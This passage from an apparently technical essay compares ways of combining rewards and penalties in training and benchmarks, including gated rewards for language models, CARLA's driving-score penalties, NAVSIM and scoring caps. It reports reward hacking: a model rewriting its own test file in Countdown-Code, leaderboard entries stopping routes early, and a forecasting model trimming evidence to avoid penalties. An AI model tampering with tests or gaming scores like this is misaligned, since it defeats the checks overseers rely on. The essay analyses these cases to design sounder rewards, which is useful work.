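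Training with the gate made Qwen3-4B's answers 44 per cent shorter than training on correctness alone did. But pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581, and accuracy on a single attempt fell from 0.503 to 0.438, a loss of about one correct answer in eight. When the auxiliary reward was useless, as with negative answers, the gate caused no measurable loss.

The same pattern appeared when the models wrote programs. When a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds was added to an equal reward for correctness, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone and 0.595 for the gate. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, the equal sum led to programs that exited at once, and pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.585 for the gate. Li and colleagues did not report results for the minimum or unequal weights on these tasks.

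On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested, the equal sum with a reward for negative answers matched correctness-only training for most of the run before accuracy collapsed to 0.044. On the smaller models, a weak penalty for moving away from the original model did not stop the collapse, and a strong one stopped nearly all learning.

### Why the minimum failed

For two yes-or-no rewards, the minimum and the product are the same: 1 if the answer is both correct and short, and 0 otherwise. This is exactly what the designer wants to reward, but training on it worked badly even by that measure. After training, 20.5 per cent of Qwen3-4B's answers were correct and short, compared with 33.2 per cent under the asymmetric gate.

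As a simplified example, suppose the model can give a brief guess that is right 20 per cent of the time, a long solution that is right 50 per cent of the time, or a short solution that is right 45 per cent of the time. These rates are close to those in the experiment. The table gives the average reward under each rule.

| Behaviour | Equal sum, halved | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum or product | Gate, λ = 1 |
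|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Long solution | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Short solution | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Every rule gives the short solution the highest reward, but a model that can't yet solve the problems briefly has to learn to do so in stages. The equal sum and the product reward a guess more than a long solution, so they steer the model away from reasoning before it has learned to reason briefly. The gate rewards long solutions, and shorter ones more. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 also favour long solutions over guesses on average, but not in groups where every answer is wrong, because scaling there restores the brevity reward to full size.

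The minimum failed differently in the negative-answer setting. On about 95 per cent of the problems, no answer could earn a reward, so the model learned nothing from them. On the rest, only negative answers earned a reward. Qwen3-4B came to give negative answers 76 per cent of the time, presumably because it was never penalised for doing so on problems with positive answers. The smaller model did not develop this tendency, but it learned less than it did when rewarded for correctness alone.

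As λ grows, the gate approaches the product because a correct long answer earns less, only 0.2 at λ = 4. But when Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model in the brevity setting, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, and no run collapsed. Group scaling, which undermined the small brevity weight, helps here. In a group where the only correct answers are long, a reward of 0.2 among zeros has the same effect as a reward of 1. A correct answer without the extra has to earn more than a wrong one, which it doesn't under the product, but under GRPO it hardly matters how much more.

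The minimum can work if correct short answers are common from the start. Before training, two Llama models already solved about half of their problems, which had been chosen to suit them. Trained on the minimum with a limit of 128 tokens, they reached single-attempt accuracies between 0.55 and 0.62, not far below the gate's 0.657 and 0.627. Training on correctness alone gave 0.766 for both.

The Llama tests also show how much a single run can depend on chance. On the 8B model, the equal sum avoided collapse and its accuracy stayed in the same range, from 0.55 to 0.62. Another rule collapsed to between 0.26 and 0.29, even though it produces exactly the same advantages as the sum after group scaling. Small differences between rules in these experiments may therefore mean little, but the symmetric rules failed too often and too badly for chance alone to explain.

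### When multiplying beats adding

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that multiplying two rewards worked well. One reward is 1 if an automatic check accepts the output and 0 otherwise. The other is the probability that the output is one of the example solutions, as estimated by a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the examples from the trained model's outputs. An output must therefore pass the check and resemble the examples to earn a high reward.

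Damani and colleagues compared this product with a sum on two tasks. The two rules performed about equally well at fixing bugs in Python programs. In the other task, Countdown-Code, the model must reach a target number by combining three or four given integers. It returns its solution together with the file that tests it, and the check runs that returned file, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. Training on the check alone led to tampering in more than 96 per cent of outputs. With the product, the tampering rate was about 1 per cent and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. The sum did much worse than the product on this task.

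Suppose the discriminator gives 0.05 to a tampered test and 0.5 to an honest attempt, and honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time. Under the sum, tampering earns 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, and an honest attempt earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70 on average. Under the product, tampering earns 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, and an honest attempt earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 on average. The product favours honest attempts because the discriminator's low score for tampering shrinks the reward for passing the check.

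The model had no such trick available in bug fixing. The tests were sound, and the discriminator mainly favoured small edits, since people usually change as little as possible when they fix a bug. A small edit can also be correct, so the two rewards rarely conflicted. The model also started at about 50 per cent accuracy, so most groups probably contained some correct fixes for it to learn from.

This product avoided the problem that the minimum had in Li and colleagues' experiments because D is a probability, not a yes-or-no verdict. A correct fix that looks unusual still earns some reward, while a wrong one earns none. The discriminator also keeps learning, which a fixed reward for brevity can't do. Tampering rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, and Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had learned to detect it by then. The protection depends on good examples, but it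 still worked when about 10 per cent of the Countdown solutions that the discriminator learned from were themselves tampered with.

### Rewards for the steps

*StructReward*, introduced earlier as a reward that pays for reasoning steps only if the final answer is correct, uses this formula:

R = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistent)

"Steps" is the share of the model's steps whose results match a checked reference solution, in the same order. "Consistent" is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the stated answer. A well-formatted correct answer earns 0.35 if none of its steps match and about 1.21 if all of them do, so correctness is rewarded even without the extra component, as in the gate of Li and colleagues.

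The format reward lies outside the gate, so when all answers in a group are wrong, normalization still scales a 0.10 difference in format reward up to a full-sized advantage. *StructReward* limits advantages to the range from −3 to 3, but this has no effect here because the largest possible advantage in a group of eight is √7, or about 2.65. The format reward is less dangerous than the brevity reward because a well-formatted answer can be as long as it needs to be, and because the format reward stops making a difference once all answers follow the format.

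The steps score divides the number of matches by the number of steps the model wrote, not by the number in the reference. This prevents a model from raising its score by adding steps, but it also means that leaving steps out isn't penalized. A response whose only step is the correct final result would normally earn the maximum, much as an almost empty reasoning block could satisfy a format gate. *StructReward* reports an average accuracy gain of 4.0 percentage points over the original models, but this reflects the whole training method, which also includes supervised examples of judging and correcting solutions.

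### A smooth gate

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. Verma first rewarded only correct answers, then gave partial credit using F1, which here measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct answer. The model still often answered from memory instead of searching, so Verma added a reward for using the retrieved text and subtracted penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed requests. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training on this sum, the training reward rose to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The run broke down at step 1,302, and doubling the maximum length only delayed the breakdown to step 1,416.

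The new reward was

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × extras

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and "extras" is the reward for using the text minus the three penalties. The multiplier on the extras is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A correct answer earns F1 in any case. The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a wrong answer after ten pointless searches costs no more than one after a single search.

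Verma argues that the smooth gate makes training more stable by keeping the reward differentiable. GRPO never differentiates the reward, so the benefit must come from partial credit. Most of that credit comes from F1 itself, because the multiplier is close to 0.73 × F1 throughout the range.

Group scaling can also weaken a smooth gate, which closes completely only when F1 is exactly 0. If every answer in a group has an F1 of 0.1, the extras count for only about 5 per cent of their normal size, but they are the only difference between the answers, so GRPO scales that difference up when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Verma had left out this division earlier in the project, which would avoid the problem, but it could occur if the same gate were used with ordinary GRPO.

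Verma tested the design by removing parts of it, and reports openly which tests are unfinished.

| Change | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Stopped at about step 600 | Collapsed, with excessive searching |
| No gate | Completed | Survived, but performed worse |
| No control on loss of variety in outputs | Completed | Unstable, and worse on questions needing several searches |
| Gate with a constant multiplier | Completed | Worst of these four |
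| No reward for using the retrieved text | Ran out of memory at about step 618 | Partial evidence that it matters |
| No penalty for the number of searches | Paused at about step 250 | None yet |
| No penalty for repeated searches | Not started | None yet |

The second row supports the gate, but less strongly than the earlier run did, because the ungated reward did not break down this time. The first row complicates the advice to put correctness first, since rewarding correctness alone was the safe choice in Li and colleagues' experiments but not here. Verma's explanation is that using several different rewards preserves some differences between answers that tie on correctness. That is plausible, but these tests do not separate it from other causes.

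### Scaling each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, change the algorithm instead of the reward. They point out that group scaling can hide how many rewards an answer has earned. Suppose a group has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the other earns both rewards, the advantages are the same.

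Their method scales each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts. Before the last step, an answer with both rewards gets 1.41 and an answer with one gets 0.71. In five runs of a tool-use task with a small Qwen model, typical scores for both correctness and format were higher than with ordinary GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, worked as well for correctness, but the model failed to learn the format.

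Scaling each reward separately does not make the more important one count for more. Suppose a group contains one long correct answer and seven short wrong ones. The correct answer gets +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for brevity, and each wrong answer gets −0.38 and +0.38. With equal weights, every total is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under the asymmetric gate, the correct answer would get +2.65. Liu and colleagues present a similar case with three answers as one that their method resolves, but with equal weights the two parts cancel there too.

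The experiments support this. Li and colleagues tested a closely related method that also scales each reward separately. With it, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 in the brevity setting was 0.217, no better than with the plain sum. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, GDPO with equal weights reduced the loss of accuracy but did not prevent it.

Unequal weights should work better with GDPO than with GRPO. GDPO applies the weights after scaling rewards within the group, so a reward weighted at 0.1 still has a small effect compared with that of groups in the same batch that contain correct answers. But Liu and colleagues found that a model may still concentrate on a much easier reward even when its weight is lower. They recommend giving the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold, and report that this conditional reward improved the prioritised goal more than a larger weight did.

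If both rewards are yes-or-no, adding a correctness reward to a brevity reward that counts only for correct answers gives R_P + R_P × R_A. This is twice Li and colleagues' gate with λ = 1, and ordinary GRPO would treat the two identically. Liu and colleagues published their version first, so Li and colleagues' main contributions are the theorems, the wider comparison of rules and the test for choosing the primary reward.

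### What has to go in front of the gate

A gate makes the whole reward depend on one check, so the reward is only as reliable as that check. If Countdown-Code had used its faulty test as the gate for a brevity bonus, a short tampered answer would have earned full marks. The model must also pass the check sometimes. If it almost never gets an answer right, Verma suggests starting with supervised examples, partial credit or easier tasks.

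Li and colleagues tested only auxiliary rewards they had built for the purpose, such as a fixed length limit or a bonus for negative answers, on models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Their theorems cover only two yes-or-no rewards, one of which is clearly primary. A production reward may contain auxiliary terms that are harder to exploit, or flaws that are harder to notice, and a larger model might solve enough problems from the start to avoid the shortcut.

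Many composite scores have no single primary reward. An invoice file needs correct values and enough of them, and neither can replace the other. A gate that requires both would score a file with correct but too few values the same as one with no correct values, which is also the weakness of the minimum rule. Graded scores such as m × B avoid this unless a factor is zero, but neither theorem covers them. Li and colleagues leave several primary rewards to future work.

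## Multiplicative penalties

A penalty factor multiplies the score once for every violation, whereas each factor in the last section's products applied only once. With a penalty factor of 0.6, five violations leave only 8 per cent of the score.

Designers multiply penalties so that good work elsewhere can't offset a violation. If a violation multiplies the score by 0.6, an output with that violation can't score above 0.6. The penalty also removes more from a better output. It takes 0.4 from a score of 1 but only 0.2 from a score of 0.5, whereas a fixed deduction takes the same amount from both. Multiplying also keeps the score above zero. Five deductions of 0.2 would reduce even a perfect score to zero, but five multipliers of 0.6 would reduce it to 0.078 and six to 0.047, so the score still distinguishes five violations from six.

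The drawback is that each further violation subtracts less from the score. The first takes 0.40 off a perfect score, and the fifth takes off only another 0.05. If a system commits more violations as it does more of its task, repeated multiplication can also give it a higher score for doing less.

### A driving score that rewarded parking

The best-documented case comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving systems. For each route, the leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction penalty:

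P = Π pⱼ^(nⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor pⱼ at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle and running one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The final score is the mean of the route scores.

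These routes are long. The 20 public validation routes average 12.4 km, with around 100 prepared traffic situations each. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this length does to the score. Suppose a car commits infractions at a steady rate, so that each kilometre multiplies its penalty by I. If it stops after a share x of a route of L kilometres, its expected score is

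S(x) = 100x × I^(Lx)

The first part grows in a straight line and the second shrinks exponentially. The slope of S is 100 × I^(Lx) × (1 + xL ln I), which is zero at

x = −1 / (L ln I)

For their own system, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 and L = 10.295 km. The natural logarithm of 0.43 is −0.844, so x is 1 / (10.295 × 0.844), or 0.115. The car therefore maximises its expected score, at 4.2, by stopping after 11.5 per cent of the route, or 1.18 km. Driving half the route would give an expected score of 0.65, and driving all of it would give 0.02.

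The best stopping distance, xL, is −1/ln I, which does not depend on the length of the route. This car should park after 1.18 km whether the route is 10 km long or 100. By then its penalty multiplier has fallen to 1/e, or 37 per cent, about the same as after two vehicle collisions (0.6² = 0.36). Any system that expects to keep less than 37 per cent of its score over a full route gains by parking before the end. On a route of 10.295 km, this applies whenever I is below 0.907. On a route of 150 metres, the threshold is about 0.001, so the formula rarely rewards parking on short routes.

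### What stopping early earned

Because I and L were only estimates, Zimmerlin and colleagues had their car stop after 1.5 km instead of 1.18 km. The leaderboard ends a route when a car does nothing for 180 simulated seconds, and the car keeps its score. Stopping this early also avoided the penalty for driving too slowly, which CARLA applies each time a car completes a quarter of the route.

They tested this on the validation routes with TransFuser++ (TF++), a model that learns to drive from camera and laser data by imitating a rule-based expert. Each figure is the mean of three evaluations.

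| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town withheld | No | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town withheld | Yes | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

In the second and fourth rows, the car drove less but no better, and its score rose fivefold in one case and more than threefold in the other. The formula predicts the right direction, but its predictions are too extreme. It gives less than 0.2 for a car that covers 69 per cent of the route, while the measured score was 0.96. This is because infractions aren't spread evenly, and a few routes with unusually few of them raise the mean.

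The two rows without early stopping show a second problem. The version trained on all towns drove further and committed fewer infractions per kilometre, yet it scored 0.12 lower because the extra distance gave it more chances to lose points. That gap is well within the noise, since identical systems differed by more than a point in repeated leaderboard submissions, but a driver that was clearly better should have scored noticeably higher.

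The system came second on the main track of the 2024 CARLA challenge. None of the leading entries that Zimmerlin and colleagues list completed more than 18.1 per cent of the test routes, and they conclude that all used some form of early stopping, deliberately or not. Low completion alone doesn't prove early stopping, since a car can also get stuck. However, the CARLA team reports that participants had learned to end the simulation partway because continuing to drive risked higher penalties than staying still.

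Good drivers had no such incentive. PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert, gets the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator. It completed 92 per cent of the route distance and scored 40.20. Its average penalty factor was 0.44, above the threshold of 0.37.

The derivation also applies beyond cars. Suppose the invoice program from the running example starts with a score equal to the share of the 40 expected fields it fills in, and each wrong value multiplies that score by 0.6. If each value has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, each filled field multiplies the expected penalty factor by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. Filling all 40 fields scores 0.96⁴⁰, or 0.195, on average. Filling only 24 scores 24/40 × 0.96²⁴, or 0.225. The program therefore scores higher on average by leaving 16 fields blank, even though each value it left out would have had a 90 per cent chance of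 being right.

### Repair by frequency

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score in which the exponent of each factor is the number of infractions per kilometre driven, rather than the total number. The penalty multiplier then no longer shrinks just because the car keeps going, and the expected score is about 100xI, which rises linearly up to the end of the route.

This change alone would have raised everyone's scores. To keep them in a familiar range, Zimmerlin and colleagues also multiplied every factor by 0.2, so hitting a pedestrian counts as 0.1 instead of 0.5. Under the new score, the TF++ version trained on all towns gets 4.94 if it drives on. Multiplying its published averages suggests it would get about 2 if it parks.

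When the penalty depends on frequencies, clean driving can offset most of the penalty for an earlier offence, which multiplication was meant to prevent. A car that hits one pedestrian in the first kilometre and then drives nine kilometres without a fault has a penalty factor of 0.5^(1/10), or 0.93, whereas the old rule would have halved its score. With the harsher factor of 0.1, the result is 0.79.

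In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) used the normalised score for the long validation routes, where they considered the official score inconsistent, and kept the official score for shorter routes. Their planner, also called PlanT 2.0, gets object positions from the simulator, so it doesn't have to recognise objects in camera images. It scored 28.6, or 13.4 when they withheld the test town from training. The expert scored 61.55. The two versions of TF++ scored 4.94 and 2.12, with the better driver clearly ahead.

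### Repair by a reciprocal

CARLA chose a different solution for Leaderboard 2.1, which it introduced in March 2025. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is now

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

The coefficient cⱼ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting another vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. With these values, a single infraction lowers the score about as much as before, but repeated infractions reduce it far less.

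| Collisions with vehicles | Leaderboard 2.0: 0.6ⁿ | Leaderboard 2.1: 1 / (1 + 0.7n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.067 |

CARLA describes this as a change from an exponential penalty to a linear one, but only the sum in the denominator is linear. The penalty multiplier is the reciprocal of that sum, so it falls steeply at first, then slowly, and never reaches zero.

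Let λ be the weighted sum of infractions that a car would commit over the full route. If it commits them at a steady rate and stops after a share x of the route, its expected score is roughly 100 × x/(1 + λx). The slope, 100/(1 + λx)², is always positive, so driving further always raises the expected score, but the curve flattens towards a ceiling of 100/λ. At λ = 10, which amounts to about 14 vehicle collisions, half the route earns 8.33 and the full route 9.09, so the second half adds less than one point out of 100.

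| Share of route driven | Old score, I = 0.43 | Normalised score, I = 0.43, original factors | Leaderboard 2.1, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 21.5 | 8.3 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 43.0 | 9.1 |

The new rule removes the reward for stopping only if infractions come at a steady rate. A car that has driven half its route without a fault has 50 points. If it will hit two vehicles in the second half, finishing lowers its score to 100/2.4, or 41.7, so stopping still scores higher. With only one collision ahead, finishing would earn 58.8. A team that knows which stretches are hard for its system could still gain by stopping before them. In the same case, finishing a 10 km route would give a higher normalised score than stopping, 65 points to 50, even with the harsher factors.

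### Results under the new rule

Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, tested TF++ under the 2.1 formula without early stopping. They averaged three runs on the same 20 validation routes, in a town the model had not seen in training. TF++ completed 39.29 per cent of the route distance with a penalty factor of 0.182, and scored 4.44. They then added a module that estimates collision risk from the last few seconds of video. After brief further training with this signal, the score rose to 5.07, a statistically significant gain across the 20 routes (p = 0.016).

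The scores are still very low, but they now better reflect how well the systems drive. TF++ had 1.65 collisions per kilometre. At that rate, a full route of 12.4 km would bring about 20 collisions, so λ would be about 14 from collisions alone. The second half of the route would then add only about 0.4 points, less than the gain from the new module. A team working on such a system therefore has no reason to make it stop early, though finishing the route adds little to the score.

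The penalty factor also remains hard to compare between systems that drive different distances. When Koran and colleagues trained the model from scratch with the new module, it completed more of the route (46.41 per cent) and had fewer collisions per kilometre than the version with brief training. But its penalty factor was lower (0.199 against 0.217), as was its score (4.88). They attribute this to infractions other than collisions. The longer distance could also explain much of the difference in penalty factor, because the 2.1 formula counts infractions without dividing by the distance driven. A rough calculation from the published averages gives nearly the same weighted number of infractions per kilometre for both versions.

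Koran and colleagues used the validation routes because the official test server was inactive. Their results show how one system scores under the new rule, but not how competing teams would respond to it.

### Factors that count only once

NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded city driving, avoids compounding by scoring short stretches of fixed length. A planner proposes four seconds of driving, and a program checks the proposal against the map and the recorded traffic. *FlowR2A* (2026) gives the formula for the first version:

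score = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12

NC means the car causes no collision, and DAC means it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, and C measures comfort. The formula multiplies a gate by a weighted sum, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes that only the added terms, such as comfort and progress, therefore allow a compromise.

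The 2025 extension added factors for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). It also added lane keeping (LK) and replaced comfort with two new measures of it (HC and EC):

score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC) / 16

Some of these factors allow partial credit rather than acting as strict gates. The collision factor can be 0, ½ or 1, according to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026). *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports a direction factor of 1 for less than 2 metres of wrong-way driving, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres and 0 beyond that. The first version measured direction but gave it a weight of zero, so driving 3 metres on the wrong side of the road, which now halves the score, had no effect. The extension also waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording committed the same violation. This avoids penalising a planner for crossing a line to get round a parked lorry, but it also means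 that a planner can copy a human mistake without penalty.

Since every proposal covers four seconds and each kind of violation counts once, a planner can't escape penalties by covering less ground. Caps triggered by violations, discussed in the next section, have the same advantage. However, a car that stays put when it could have driven on gets 0 for progress but may get full marks for everything else, for a total of 7/12 (0.58) in the first version and 11/16 (0.69) in the extension. Attempting an otherwise perfect drive therefore has a higher expected score than standing still only if the risk of a violation that zeroes the score is below 42 per cent in the first version and 31 per cent in the extension.

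The extension also tests the planner in follow-up scenes near the point where the first plan ends. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the first score is then multiplied by the weighted average of the later ones, so a planner that scores 0.8 in both stages ends up with 0.64.

Readers can't recompute a score with multiplicative penalties from the averages of its parts. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) notes that NAVSIM multiplies the terms within each scene and then averages the results. CARLA does the same for each route. In the first row of the TF++ table, the average route completion (68.53) times the average infraction multiplier (0.04) is 2.7, but the score is 0.96, because the car tended to commit the most infractions on the routes where it got furthest.

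A much older factor of this kind deals with the opposite end of the problem. BLEU, the word-overlap measure from 2002 on which CodeBLEU builds, looks only at the share of the output's word sequences that match the reference, so a system could do well by translating only the easy phrases. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, which is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise

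exp(1 − r/c)

where c is the length of the output and r that of the reference. An output with 90 per cent of the reference length keeps 89 per cent of its score, and one with half the length keeps 37 per cent. BLEU calculates this factor once from the total length of the test set, so one terse sentence does no harm if others are longer. The rest of the score is a geometric mean, whose hidden exchange rates come up in a later section.

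BLEU, like the normalised driving score, multiplies a measure of completeness by a rate of success, and a rate does not get worse just because the system produces more. The old CARLA score multiplied completeness by a penalty for the total number of errors, and on a long route that total grew too fast for completeness to compensate.

### Penalty factors in a training reward

*CaRL* (2025) provides evidence that multiplicative penalties can work in training. Rewards for driving usually add up many terms, such as progress, position and orientation. With a popular reward of this kind, the common training algorithm PPO failed when the researchers increased the number of examples per update, which limits how far such training can scale. They replaced the sum with a single term, route completion, and infractions either end the drive or multiply that term by a factor below 1. With this reward, using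 more examples per update improved performance. After 300 million training samples, the system scored 64 on the Longest6 v2 benchmark, far ahead of other reinforcement learning methods with more complex rewards.

The new reward has fewer terms than the old one and multiplies instead of adding, so the result supports the design as a whole but can't show how much multiplication contributed. The test routes are also only about 1.5 km long, and by the formula above, a driver would benefit from stopping early on them only if its I were below 0.51. Gerstenecker and colleagues later reached 74.7 on the same benchmark with PlanT 2.0, which imitates an expert and needs no reward.

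A designer who gives the reward step by step can also prevent early stopping by applying the penalty factor only to progress made after an infraction. The car then keeps the reward it already has, and driving on always adds to it.

Language models can also avoid penalties by doing less. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trained models to predict events as if from an earlier cutoff date, such as how five shares would perform over the next six months. The model lists dated pieces of evidence, reasons from them and makes a prediction. Any claim that relies on information from after the cutoff is a leak, and the reward is multiplied by exp(−0.5n) for n leaked claims. Each leak therefore multiplies the reward by about 0.61, and five leaks leave 0.08 of it.

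The easiest way to leak less is to claim less. In Zhang and Stadie's third version of the reward, the number of evidence items fell from between 7 and 9 to between 3 and 5 during training, and the reasoning shrank from more than 150 words to between 60 and 80. The reward for outputs without leaks depended on accuracy and on how much of its evidence the model cited, and a short list is easy to cite in full. The fourth version added two factors, for the number of items and for the length of the reasoning:

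R = accuracy × max(share cited, 0.20) × min(items/8, 1) × min(words/120, 1)

A perfect prediction from four items, all cited, in 60 words of reasoning now earns 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same prediction from eight items, all cited, in 120 words earns 1. Zhang and Stadie based the targets on what the models produced before training, so a normal output loses nothing, and going beyond the targets earns no extra reward. The floor of 0.20 lets a model that cites none of its evidence still learn from differences in accuracy.

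With these factors, evidence and reasoning stayed close to their original length in all six training runs. The fourth version also added a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the factors may not be the only cause. They also measure only the number of items and words, not their quality, so padding would satisfy both.

This design never weighs accuracy directly against leaks. The model writes twelve outputs for each prompt. If any of them contains a leak, all twelve are scored on leaks, and clean outputs with good evidence get a small bonus. Only a group without leaks is scored on accuracy. An earlier version added the two rewards, and within 50 steps the share of evidence cited fell from 88 to 53 per cent. Switching between rewards makes the training curve hard to read, because the average reward can fall when the outputs improve. A group with a single leaked claim averages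 about 0.97 before bonuses, but once that leak disappears, the average may drop to 0.6 because the reward now measures accuracy.

In the final tests of two models on three kinds of prediction, leaked claims fell from 2.1–12.7 per cent to 0.6–3.7 per cent. Accuracy rose in five of the six cases and fell from 0.690 to 0.630 in the sixth. The model in that case had started with the highest leakage rate, so some of its earlier accuracy probably came from knowing the outcome. The same language model checked the dates in training and in the final tests, and claims without a date counted as clean. Part of the improvement could therefore come from dating claims in ways this checker accepts, rather than from better use of evidence.

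## Caps, clips and floors

A cap, clip or floor keeps the score constant over part of its range, even when the work gets better or worse. Within that part, a reader can't use the score to tell outputs apart, and an optimiser gets no signal for choosing between them. A multiplicative penalty still lowers the score at least slightly with each further violation, even with the shallow curve of CARLA's Leaderboard 2.1.

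### Where the score stops moving

A component cap limits how much one component can contribute to the total. A triggered cap limits the total once an output breaks a rule, and a gate is a triggered cap with a limit of zero. A clip keeps a value within a range by setting anything beyond either end to that end. A floor stops a value from falling below a minimum.

The table applies each device separately to three outputs from the running example. Output C still scores 0, because its file doesn't parse.

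| Device | A, nearly complete | B, hollow | D, incomplete but correct | Flat stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.30 | 0.57 | None |
| Component cap: coverage counts for at most 0.8 | 0.756 | 0.27 | 0.57 | Coverage from 0.8 to 1 |
| Triggered cap: total at most 0.5 after an invented field | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Everything that would have scored above 0.5 |
| Clip: (S − 0.2) / 0.6, kept between 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.62 | S below 0.2 or above 0.8 |
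| Floor: m counts for at least 0.4 | 0.801 | 0.40 | 0.57 | m from 0 to 0.4 |

Suppose each output contains one invented field, such as a discount that appears nowhere on the invoice, and this triggers the cap. A and D both fall to 0.5, so their scores no longer differ. A second invented field wouldn't lower them further. The hollow output already scored below 0.5, so even its first invented field doesn't lower its score.

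Inventing values can even raise a score that is below the cap. A correct file like D but with a coverage of only 0.3, for example, scores 0.47. If the program guesses values for another tenth of the fields, coverage rises to 0.4 and B to 0.52. If the guesses also lower m to 0.95, the file scores 0.49, which is still under the cap.

Halving the score after a violation would also limit scores to 0.5, but it would keep the outputs in order, at 0.40 for A, 0.29 for D and 0.15 for the hollow file. A cap is better suited to violations such as copying the answers, which make the rest of the work nearly irrelevant, so the order of outputs with that violation hardly matters.

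The floor in the last row has the opposite purpose. A low factor shrinks all the differences in the rest of the score, and a floor, such as the 0.20 in Zhang and Stadie's reward, preserves some of them. The drawback in the running example is that the hollow file's score rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and a file with the same structure but every value wrong would also get 0.40.

### A cap for broken research

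Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI4S*, used a triggered cap to evaluate AI agents on 36 computational research scenarios, from protein design to the analysis of mineral spectra. Each agent produces a repository of code, data and reports, which gets a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.40 × accuracy + 0.35 × workflow + 0.25 × reproducibility)

If the agent read withheld evaluation data or broke a scientific rule that the scenario treats as fatal, the score is capped at 2.0. A scenario can set a different cap. Perfect reproducibility alone would earn more than 2.0. Under the 2.0 cap, repositories that would have scored 9 and 3 both get 2.0, and one that would have scored 1.5 keeps that score.

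The program that detects the violation has to be reliable because so much of the score depends on it. An early version searched the text for forbidden terms and produced 17 false positives, because those terms also appeared in disclaimers and in notes on where data came from. An agent could therefore trigger the cap by stating that it had not used the withheld data. Zhang and colleagues replaced the search with an analysis of which files the code reads, and rescored all 155 evaluations in their comparison.

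A single false positive can change which agent leads, even when scores are averaged. In a task with five scenarios, cutting one repository's score from 8 to 2 lowers the task's mean by 1.2 points. The OpenAI4S agent leads the coding agent Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.2, by 7.83 to 6.36 overall, but by only about 0.04 when the protein tasks are left out. One wrongly capped repository would reverse the 0.04-point lead.

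### Measuring AI against a human ceiling

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, scores AI systems on small puzzle games. A game comes without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by taking actions. Each level's score compares the number of actions a the AI system took with a human baseline h:

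level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Because the ratio is squared, a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 0.25, and one that needs ten times as many gets 0.01. A level that the system doesn't complete scores 0.

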